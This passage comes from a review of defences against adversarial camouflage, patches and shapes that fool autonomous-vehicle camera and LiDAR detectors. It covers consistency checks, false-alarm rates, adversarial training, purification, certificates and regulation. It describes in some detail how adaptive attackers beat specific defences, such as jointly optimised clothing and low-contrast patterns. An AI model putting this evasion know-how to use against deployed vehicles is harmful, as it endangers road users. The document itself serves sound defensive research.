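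On BDD100K, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of ordinary objects and caught over 99% of attacks by people who didn't know about it. Attackers who knew about it also tried to change the bounding box's shape from wide to tall. The detection rate against these attackers fell to 86% with the largest patches, and to 42% when the noise could cover more than half the image.

The team then gave the network two more inputs, the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. In CARLA, this raised the detection rate to 99% for patches and 97% for the larger areas. The paper's abstract reports the 99% with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate in the simulator was 8%. An attacker who could also falsify the speed sensor and the LiDAR reduced the detection rate to 73%.

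On real roads, Man and colleagues displayed patterns and pictures on a moving vehicle, using either a mounted screen or a projector. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

PercepGuard gets the label and the movement from the same camera, so an attacker may be able to control both with one pattern. Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard against the patterned umbrellas they had designed to mislead drones. They counted an alarm whenever the network did not recognise the box's movement as a pedestrian's. When they designed the pattern to keep the movement plausible, the alarm rate was 2.8%, lower than the 5% that PercepGuard produces with no attack.

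Xie and colleagues also tested the umbrellas against *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), which checks an object's parts instead of its path. It checks whether the visible components fit the label, such as the limbs of a supposed person. The umbrellas caused relatively many alarms, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the fact that their pattern did not fool the object detector consistently. They had to rebuild part of VOGUES, so the result may not match the original exactly. Muller and colleagues report that attackers who know about VOGUES need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers.

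Measuring the movement with a different sensor makes the attacker's task much harder. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) applies this idea to ports, where a hostile uncrewed boat may look like a fishing boat or a yacht. A shore camera classifies the boat, and radar measures its movement. The check has limits for speed and for how quickly the boat approaches the protected site, set separately for each type of vessel where there is enough data. Among simulated boats that camera software had labelled as recreational, the check flagged 93% to 94% of direct approaches that were mostly too slow to exceed the speed limit.

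Disguising the hull does not change the radar measurement, so the attacker has to change how the boat moves. A boat that stays below both limits escapes the check but takes longer to arrive, which gives guards more time to notice it by other means. However, the approaches were simulated, and ships' broadcast positions were used in place of radar tracks. Real radar tracks are noisier, and the software must match each one to the right boat in the camera image.

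### Reasoning from several cues

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies objects by combining their size, surface texture and behaviour with their interactions with other road users, such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist. The software scores how well each possible label fits this evidence, then searches for the combination of labels that best fits the whole scene. A patch can spoil the texture, but a car that the detector labels as a pedestrian is still about four metres long, so its size contradicts the label.

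Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on tens of thousands of short object clips from nuScenes, KITTI and CARLA. It detected over 99% of the wrong labels and suggested the correct label for at least 98%. The false-alarm rate was about 5% on nuScenes and CARLA and zero on KITTI. They also report that PhySense and the detector both gave wrong labels for about 5% of objects in nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with a correction rate of 98%.

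Most of the errors were mix-ups between cars and trucks, which would rarely change how a vehicle drives. The check takes 0.037 seconds on average and, in the simulator, shifted the car's path by less than 3 centimetres in each direction. The team also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours to test the method with printed, displayed and projected patterns.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry instead of learned behaviour. The software picks out distinctive points in the camera picture, such as corners and edges, and works out their 3D positions. It then predicts where each point will appear in the next frame and measures the error. If the driving system reports an obstacle 10 metres ahead but the points inside the box marking it move as if they were on a kerb 50 metres away, the error jumps and the software raises an alarm. This takes less than a tenth of a second on an ordinary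 processor.

The simulated attacks inserted false data directly into Apollo, so they did not include the effects of a real object's surface or shape. Xu and colleagues also chose their alarm thresholds after comparing normal and attacked runs, and the clear separation between the two may not hold on unfamiliar streets.

The table compares how the five methods for road vehicles were tested. None of the main tests used a car covered in adversarial camouflage or an object with an optimised shape.

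| Work | Attacks in the main tests | Result when the attacker knew of the check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Digital noise, one printed stop sign | AUC fell from as much as 99.9% to 95% | About 0.05 seconds per frame |
| Sahu and colleagues | Simulated blur, interference and noise | Not tested | 0.00016 seconds |
| Man and colleagues | Digital, displayed and projected patches | Detection fell to 86%, or 42% for large areas | Five frames |
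| Yu and colleagues | Printed, displayed and projected patches | Tested; harder to fool but "not bulletproof" | 0.037 seconds |
| Xu and colleagues | False data inserted into the software | Main attacks did not adapt to the check | Under 0.1 seconds |

### Why a hidden object is harder to notice than a false one

A vehicle can examine a false object's position, size and path, any of which may be physically implausible. Earlier LiDAR research used this to detect nonexistent cars that attackers create by firing laser signals at a sensor. Such a car tends to appear suddenly, without matching points in earlier scans. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reported that comparing successive scans caught over 98% of false vehicles, and *ADoPT* (2023) reported 97.2% for a method that compares clusters of individual points.

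PercepGuard and PhySense need a box, label or path to check, so they cannot help if the detector misses a camouflaged car completely. The vehicle then needs some other reason to expect an object there.

If an object's detection box disappears, PhyScout uses the object's last known speed to predict where it should be. If the object's distinctive points are still at the predicted place, the object is probably still there, and the software raises an alarm. This check requires the detector to have found the object at least once, so it is never triggered by a parked car whose pattern hides it from the moment it comes into view.

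Another sensor can also reveal an object that the camera misses. In the port study, a boat hidden from the camera still leaves a radar track with no matching camera detection, which is enough to raise an alarm. In Reifschneider's digital tests, adversarial hull patches hid boats in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made the software classify a hostile boat as harmless. Checking radar tracks against camera detections would therefore catch the successful patches, but not a boat physically disguised as a yacht, because the camera would still detect that boat and its radar track would have a match.

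The same check would be noisier on land, where radar and LiDAR also pick up lamp posts, bushes and walls that a camera detector has no class for. It would also fail against objects designed to fool every sensor's detector at once, because the detectors would all miss the object and their outputs would match. Checking the raw LiDAR points might still help, since these objects do return points.

A check that compares an object's label with its movement might miss the camouflage that shifts a car's detected box and makes the car seem to drift sideways. The label is still correct, and cars do sometimes drift sideways. Comparing the camera's estimate of the car's position with the LiDAR's would be a better test.

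### 360 alarms an hour

Suppose a check examines 10 frames a second and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of them. In an hour of ordinary driving, the number of false alarms is

$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times 0.01 = 360$$

That is one false alarm every ten seconds. To have only one in 1,000 hours, the check could be wrong about at most one frame in 36 million.

None of the road tests comes close to demonstrating an acceptably low false-alarm rate. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but even if those samples were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.17%, or about 60 alarms an hour. A detector with an AUC of 99.9% could still wrongly flag 1% of clean pictures at a threshold that catches every attack.

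Some studies count false alarms per object instead of per frame. At PercepGuard's rate of 5%, a car that tracked 500 objects in an hour would raise 25 false alarms. The port check, which counts them per approaching vessel, wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless vessels overall and 12.3% of recreational ones, a rate that Reifschneider says may determine whether guards can manage the workload.

One remedy is to wait for several suspicious frames in a row. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate per frame and $c$ the chance that one false alarm follows another in the next frame. If the vehicle reacts only after $n$ in a row, the expected number of separate reactions per hour is

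$$A = 36{,}000\,f\,(1-c)\,c^{\,n-1}$$

The table uses a false-alarm rate of 1% and three invented values of $c$.

| Suspicious frames required | Time in view | Independent frames ($c$ = 1%) | $c$ = 50% | $c$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 356 | 180 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.3 seconds | 0.04 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 | 1 second | Almost none | 0.35 | 14 |

Waiting for three frames would almost solve the problem if frames were independent, but false alarms probably cluster, as missed detections do. For example, an advert on a bus could confuse a check for as long as it stays in view. With $c$ at 90%, the vehicle would still react to false alarms 14 times an hour even if it waited a full second, in which time a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres.

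*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposed waiting as long as the tracker remembers a lost object before raising an alarm, because the vehicle can ignore shorter disappearances. This works against attacks that hide an object, but an attack that shifts an object's detected box can redirect its track long before the alarm would sound.

Rather than wait, a vehicle may do better to react only when two models disagree in a way that would change its planned path. It wouldn't need to react to a disagreement about whether something is a car or a truck, or about an object behind a fence. This rule would probably eliminate most of PhySense's false alarms.

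Even a good filter would leave mostly false alarms because attacks are rare. If a vehicle met one attack in 10,000 hours and raised one false alarm an hour, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be genuine. The false alarms could still be useful if they revealed ordinary perception errors, since missing a pedestrian is dangerous whatever the cause.

### What should the vehicle do after an alarm?

A consistency check shows that estimates disagree, but not necessarily which one is wrong. PhySense also suggests a replacement label. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller with prepared actions, such as parking safely, but leave this to future work.

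Slowing down is a sensible first response to many alarms. Under the firm braking assumed in the stop-sign tests, reducing speed from 30 to 20 miles an hour shortens the stopping distance from about 15 metres to 7. It also lets the sensors capture more frames before the vehicle reaches the object. If the disagreement continues, the vehicle could ask a remote operator for help or pull over. Stopping in a motorway lane could be more dangerous than the error that caused the alarm.

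The right response also depends on the suspected error. A vehicle that slows down because it wrongly suspects it has missed an obstacle usually loses a few seconds, but one that dismisses a real pedestrian as a phantom may kill someone. The vehicle should therefore delete a suspected phantom from its plan only if evidence beyond the alarm strongly supports doing so.

Too much caution can keep a vehicle from finishing its route. Interfuser, one of the driving systems in the AD² study, has a safety controller that limits risky actions. Even without an attack, Interfuser drove slowly and made unnecessary stops, so it ran out of time after completing 74% of its route. Sahu and colleagues credit the same controller with making Interfuser more resistant to attack than the other system they tested. The evidence for this is weak, because Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without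 one, which suggests that the results vary a lot between runs.

A cautious response also lets attackers target the alarm itself. Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi no longer has to make it detect a particular object. They can cause any disagreement that the check detects, which is easier than controlling both estimates. An attacker who knows the rules could provoke stops repeatedly, much as the man in Denver does with traffic cones.

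Developers can limit this by making the response proportionate. The vehicle might slow slightly after one alarm, but stop fully only if there is an obstacle in its path or the disagreement lasts. Once someone has confirmed that a stationary object is harmless, developers could also prevent it from triggering a response every time a car passes. For that, a robotaxi company would need to record where its alarms occur and send someone to check any spot that keeps causing them. The cause might be an adversarial object or something harmless, such as a life-sized photograph of a pedestrian on a bus shelter.

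## Can the manipulation be removed or made harmless?

An attack that doesn't change the detector's output is harmless even if the vehicle never notices it. Developers can try to prevent such changes by training the detector on attacks, by erasing suspicious patterns from the image before detection, or by proving mathematically that a limited class of attacks will fail. Training has worked best so far against patterns that cover a large surface, though most of the evidence comes from clothing, not cars. Erasing works fairly well on small patches but poorly on full camouflage, which current proofs don't cover at all.

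### Training a detector on attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a model to make few errors on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training adjusts it to make few errors on the most misleading version of each picture that an attacker could produce within some limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is the correct answer, $\delta$ is a change to the picture and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. $L$ measures the error of the model $f$, whose parameters are $\theta$. The software repeatedly attacks the current model to find the change in $S$ that causes the largest error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The choice of $S$ matters a great deal because the model mainly learns to resist changes like those in $S$, while a real attacker can use any change that works.

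In 2020, Tu and colleagues tested two ways of training a detector to resist their rooftop objects. The simpler one put random shapes on the roofs of cars in the training scans. The other was a low-compute form of adversarial training, which made the shape slightly more misleading after each update to the detector and regularly started again from a new random shape. The team then optimised a new object against each retrained detector, which is the right way to test a defence. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4% with random shapes and 10.8% with adversarial training. The detector's AP on ordinary scans hardly changed, at 0.744 before retraining, 0.749 with random shapes and 0.740 with adversarial training.

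Most of the benefit therefore came from training the detector on some cars with strange loads, which takes little extra effort and also helps it detect cars carrying real furniture. But every object in training and testing sat on a roof, so the result is weak evidence that such training would help detect a pedestrian carrying a box. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found recent LiDAR detectors as vulnerable as their predecessors. They argue that benchmarks should reward robustness as well as accuracy.

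Lyu and colleagues retrained their BEV models on 500 simulated samples of a car wearing the finished BEVCA camouflage. BEVFormer-base recovered almost completely, with its AP rising from 0.191 to 0.615, compared with 0.618 for a normally painted car. The smaller versions recovered less. BEVFormer-small rose from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for normal paint, and BEVFormer-tiny rose only from 0.381 to 0.416, compared with 0.514.

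This is a much easier test than the one from 2020. The camera positions differed from those in training, but the camouflage was the same, so a model could do well just by learning that this pattern means "car". One of the models that mark vehicles on a map even scored higher on the camouflaged car after retraining (0.614) than it had on the normal car before retraining (0.509). Lyu and colleagues did not optimise a new camouflage against the retrained models. They also don't report how well those models detect normally painted cars, so we don't know whether retraining made them less accurate on such cars.

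Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, found that training on many patterns that cover the whole object weakens the defense. When they doubled the size of the training patches, the detector's AP against one kind of adversarial clothing fell from 0.51 to 0.25. They suspect that a large, unrestricted pattern hides so much of the object that the model has too little left to learn from.

PBCAT instead trains the detector on pictures that combine faint noise over the whole image with small, strong patches, placed on the parts of each object where a change would most affect the detector. The training pictures contained no adversarial clothing, yet the detector's AP against two kinds of it was 0.60 and 0.56, even when the attacker had full access to the trained model. Without any defence, AP was close to zero. Training with patches alone gave almost no protection against the clothing.

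PBCAT's result against adversarial clothing is probably the most encouraging one for defending against camouflaged cars, because clothing and car wraps both cover most of an object. But on DN-DETR, a newer type of detector, PBCAT reached 0.57 against one clothing pattern and only 0.17 against the other. The team also did not test it on camouflaged vehicles.

PBCAT reduced AP on one set of ordinary pictures from 0.962 to 0.954, a drop of 0.8 points. That may be too much, because Raff and colleagues calculate that a defence against very rare attacks may be worth losing only about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The comparison is rough, since AP and accuracy are different measures. Still, Tu and colleagues' random shapes look like the better choice because they caused no measurable loss.

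### Erasing a pattern before detection

Purification cleans the detector's input and leaves the detector unchanged. The simplest methods blur the picture or compress it as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. A newer method, DiffPure, adds random noise and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn the noisy picture back into a natural-looking one. This is meant to remove the attack along with the noise. According to *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), all these methods assume that an adversarial change differs statistically from natural images, for example by being finely detailed or confined to a small area.

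A camouflaged car may not fit that assumption. Lyu and colleagues tested simple filters on BEVFormer-base, and the table shows some of the resulting AP scores.

| Filter | Normal paint | BEVCA camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.191 |
| Mild JPEG compression | 0.615 | 0.150 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.620 | 0.113 |
| Light blur of the pictures | 0.617 | 0.171 |
| Strong blur of the pictures | 0.612 | 0.283 |
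| Strong blur of the model's internal map | 0.482 | 0.121 |

Lyu and colleagues write that severe compression can slightly weaken the attack, but in their figures it makes the attack stronger. Only strongly blurring the pictures helped, and it restored about a fifth of the lost AP. Compression probably fails because the optimiser penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which produces broad areas of colour with little fine detail to remove. Compression may then do more damage to the real car's remaining visible features, such as the edges of its wheels and lights. The defence DefenseSplat had a similar problem with disguises in scene files.

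Other methods look for the suspicious area and mask it or fill it in. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on 94 types of patch, using pictures of people. Averaged over 11 detectors, AP was 0.31 without a defence, 0.77 with NutNet and 0.56 with DIFFender. Both defences use generative models to find areas that don't look like ordinary pictures. NutNet takes about 0.07 seconds per picture, which might be fast enough for a car. DIFFender takes about 12 seconds, and a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 170 metres in that time.

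Most of the defences barely improved detection when the patches looked natural, like a dog or a cartoon. Zheng and colleagues say these patches bypass the defences, but they were also much weaker attacks. With NutNet, the detectors' AP was about 0.81 against natural-looking patches and 0.72 against a standard, noisier one, so the natural patches still did less damage. Attackers can do better by generating the natural-looking image specifically to mislead. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), one such attack on image classifiers became more successful after DiffPure had cleaned the pictures.

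A more basic problem is that perfectly masking a camouflage that covers a car's whole body also hides the body, whereas masking a patch that covers a tenth of the car leaves the detector most of it to recognise. In simulated vehicle tests, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) found that two patch removers erased noisy patches perfectly but failed to detect a mosaic-like camouflage. One also tended to mask too much of the vehicle when it filled out the shape of a patch it had found.

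Blurring a suspicious area does less damage than masking it, because some of the object's outline survives. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which blurs areas where brightness varies unusually strongly at fine or medium scales. An attacker can avoid the blur by using a low-contrast pattern, so ASD then passes the picture to an adversarially trained detector, which is mostly unaffected by such weak patterns.

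The table compares the AP of one detector, Faster R-CNN, under several defences, each tested against attackers who knew about that defence. Jedi is a filter that looks for areas with unusually varied pixels and fills them in.

| Defence | No attack | Small patch | Clothes with a repeating pattern | Clothes in camouflage colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Jedi | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
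| Adversarial training with faint noise only | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| PBCAT | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| ASD with adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

A filter that fails alone can therefore still help a better-trained detector. The gain was smallest for the camouflage colours, probably because a limited palette keeps the contrast low. On a broader set of everyday objects, ASD and the training together reduced a stricter version of AP from 0.374 to 0.349, so the defence does lower detection accuracy, although the column without an attack shows no loss. PBCAT and ASD come from the same research group at Tsinghua University, which also helped to design the clothing attacks. The group knows the attacks well, but an independent test would be more convincing.

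No one seems to have published a test of a generative purifier such as DiffPure or NutNet on a fully camouflaged car. Zheng and colleagues list patterns printed on clothes and cars as future work.

### Why a misleading shape is harder to erase

A filter can freely change a car's colours in an image because they have almost no bearing on whether the car is an obstacle. The detector may still find the car if enough of its outline remains. A filter has much less freedom to change a misleading shape. The LiDAR points from that shape are correct measurements of a solid surface, and deleting them could remove a real obstacle from the vehicle's data.

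A filter could instead try to restore the object's original shape, but that shape can't be determined from the sensor data. A box that was dented later produces the same points as a box manufactured with the same dents. Some misleading objects have nothing unusual to correct, such as the plain sphere on a car's roof or the everyday objects that pedestrians carried in the LiDAR tests.

Smoothing the point cloud would help only if the attack depended on fine detail, and Cheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that it doesn't. In a simulated scene where a car cuts in ahead, they added random noise to the points, which should blur small features. The AP of PointPillars for a car with one of their optimised objects fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while for an unaltered car it rose from 0.61 to 0.73. With a plain sphere on the car, AP also fell, from 0.58 to 0.41. The shape's effect survived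 the loss of its finer details, but this was only one detector in a simulator, and adding noise is not the same as applying a smoothing filter.

A rooftop object is a partial exception, because if the software could identify and remove the object's points, the car underneath would still return points of its own. The system should remove them only from a copy of the data and keep the original points as a warning that something solid is there. For most misleading shapes, training on a wider range of objects is a more natural defence than removing points.

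### What a certificate guarantees

Each of these defences has passed tests against particular attacks, and a cleverer attack might still defeat it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed on a given picture. The proof often relies on masking. Suppose a mask $m$ covers every pixel that the attacker's patch can change. Then the picture outside the mask is the same with and without the patch:

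$$(x+\delta)\odot(1-m)=x\odot(1-m)$$

Here $m$ is 1 where the mask covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the mask covers the whole patch and the detector still finds the object, it will find it whatever the attacker prints on the patch. Nobody knows in advance where the patch will be, so the software has to try many masks. The object is certified if, for every position the patch could take, at least one mask covers the patch and still lets the detector find the object.

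ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for object detectors, draws lines across the picture and masks one side of each line at a time. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the masking doesn't depend on the patch's shape, size or location, and the defence lowers performance on clean pictures by only about 1%. However, Zheng and colleagues note that the certificate requires the user to specify how many patches there can be and how large they are, and that the computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches.

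A simple case shows why the size matters. Suppose a patch as tall as the car covers a fraction $q$ of its width, and the software uses only vertical lines. The worst position for the patch is the middle, which leaves at most $(1-q)/2$ of the car visible on either side. A patch covering 20% of the width leaves 40% of the car, which may be enough for a detector. A pattern covering 90% leaves 5%, which almost certainly isn't. With full camouflage, any mask that covers the whole pattern also covers nearly the whole car, so the proof fails.

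The argument also fails for a changed shape, because the equation requires everything outside the mask to stay the same, and a new shape can move the object's outline, cast a different shadow and hide other parts of the scene. It also changes the LiDAR data, which a certificate for camera pictures doesn't cover. A proof about shapes would have to cover every object an attacker could build within some limit, seen from every relevant position.

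Some certificates guarantee a warning instead of a correct answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which is guaranteed to detect every harmful patched version of a certified picture. Earlier methods of this kind couldn't certify a picture that the model already misclassified, or one for which different masks led to different labels. HiCert can certify some of those pictures, but its guarantee still covers only patches.

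In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, ObjectSeeker achieved an AP of 0.69 against a single patch on YOLOv3, while NutNet, which has no proven guarantee, achieved 0.87. These scores understate ObjectSeeker's value because its guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. ObjectSeeker could help protect a stop sign against a small sticker.

### An attacker who knows the defence

The most important requirement for a fair test of a defence is an attacker who adapts to it. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed patterned shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning on the spot in them. An adversarially trained detector missed the wearer in 5% of frames when the team had optimised the pattern against an undefended detector, but in 77% when they optimised a new pattern against the trained detector itself.

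The team then optimised one set of clothes against three models at once. The clothes succeeded in 65% to 98% of frames against each of the nine defences tested, seven of which were not used in the optimisation, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which defence a company uses.

Attackers who adapt to a defence don't always restore the attack's full effect. In *DRIFT* (2026), a patch designed to mislead robot models succeeded in 2% of cases after JPEG compression, and in 28.7% when the attacker accounted for the compression. Compression was a much weaker defence than it first appeared, but it still reduced the attack's success.

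A good adaptive test has to try more than one approach. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tried three against ASD. One optimised the pattern through the filter and the detector together, one penalised the features that ASD looks for, and one limited the pattern's contrast to keep it below ASD's threshold. With an ordinary detector behind the filter, limiting the contrast did the most damage, reducing AP to 0.59, while the other two left it at 0.72. Testing only one of the others would have made the defence look stronger than it was. Random defences need particular care. Zheng and colleagues found that DIFFender's randomness made adaptive attacks harder to optimise, but a failed search doesn't prove that no working pattern exists. An attacker could average over the randomness, much as EOT averages over viewpoints.

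The test should also include printed objects, because a defence that does well in digital tests can still fail on real clothes. Jedi had the best digital score of the nine defences against the jointly optimised pattern, yet it missed the wearer in 87.5% of real frames and ranked only fifth. The PBCAT and ASD papers both argue that digital tests are harder because printing usually weakens an attack, which is often true but not in this case. PBCAT and ASD have been tested on real clothing only in existing videos of patterns designed before either defence existed, so nobody has yet shown that they withstand a printed pattern made to defeat them.

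For vehicles, a fair test would optimise a new camouflage or shape against the defended model and try it in places and on cars that the defence's designers did not use. It would also measure the model's performance on normal objects and on the controls that many of the attack studies lacked, such as randomly patterned cars or plain spheres.

### What regulators ask of manufacturers

Cheng and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as a reason to test physical attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist manipulation, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". But the Act largely exempts cars, which fall under the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. The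 Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk rules therefore matters less for cars than the content of those vehicle rules.

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. Manufacturers must have an approved system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test its protections and monitor attacks after sale. The regulation's list of example threats mostly covers hacked servers, communications and software updates, and tampering with the vehicle itself. A patterned car at the roadside involves none of these. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, which could include such a car, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for it. The regulation doesn't apply in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

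ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI safety in road vehicles. It guides developers in setting safety requirements for an AI component, choosing suitable data, gathering evidence that the component meets the requirements and monitoring it in use. The specification is voluntary. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate for camouflaged cars or misleading shapes. A manufacturer could therefore retrain a detector on one known camouflage, test it on that same camouflage and present the result as evidence of robustness. An approval authority could prevent this by asking for the results of an adaptive attack, preferably one run by a team that did not build the defence.
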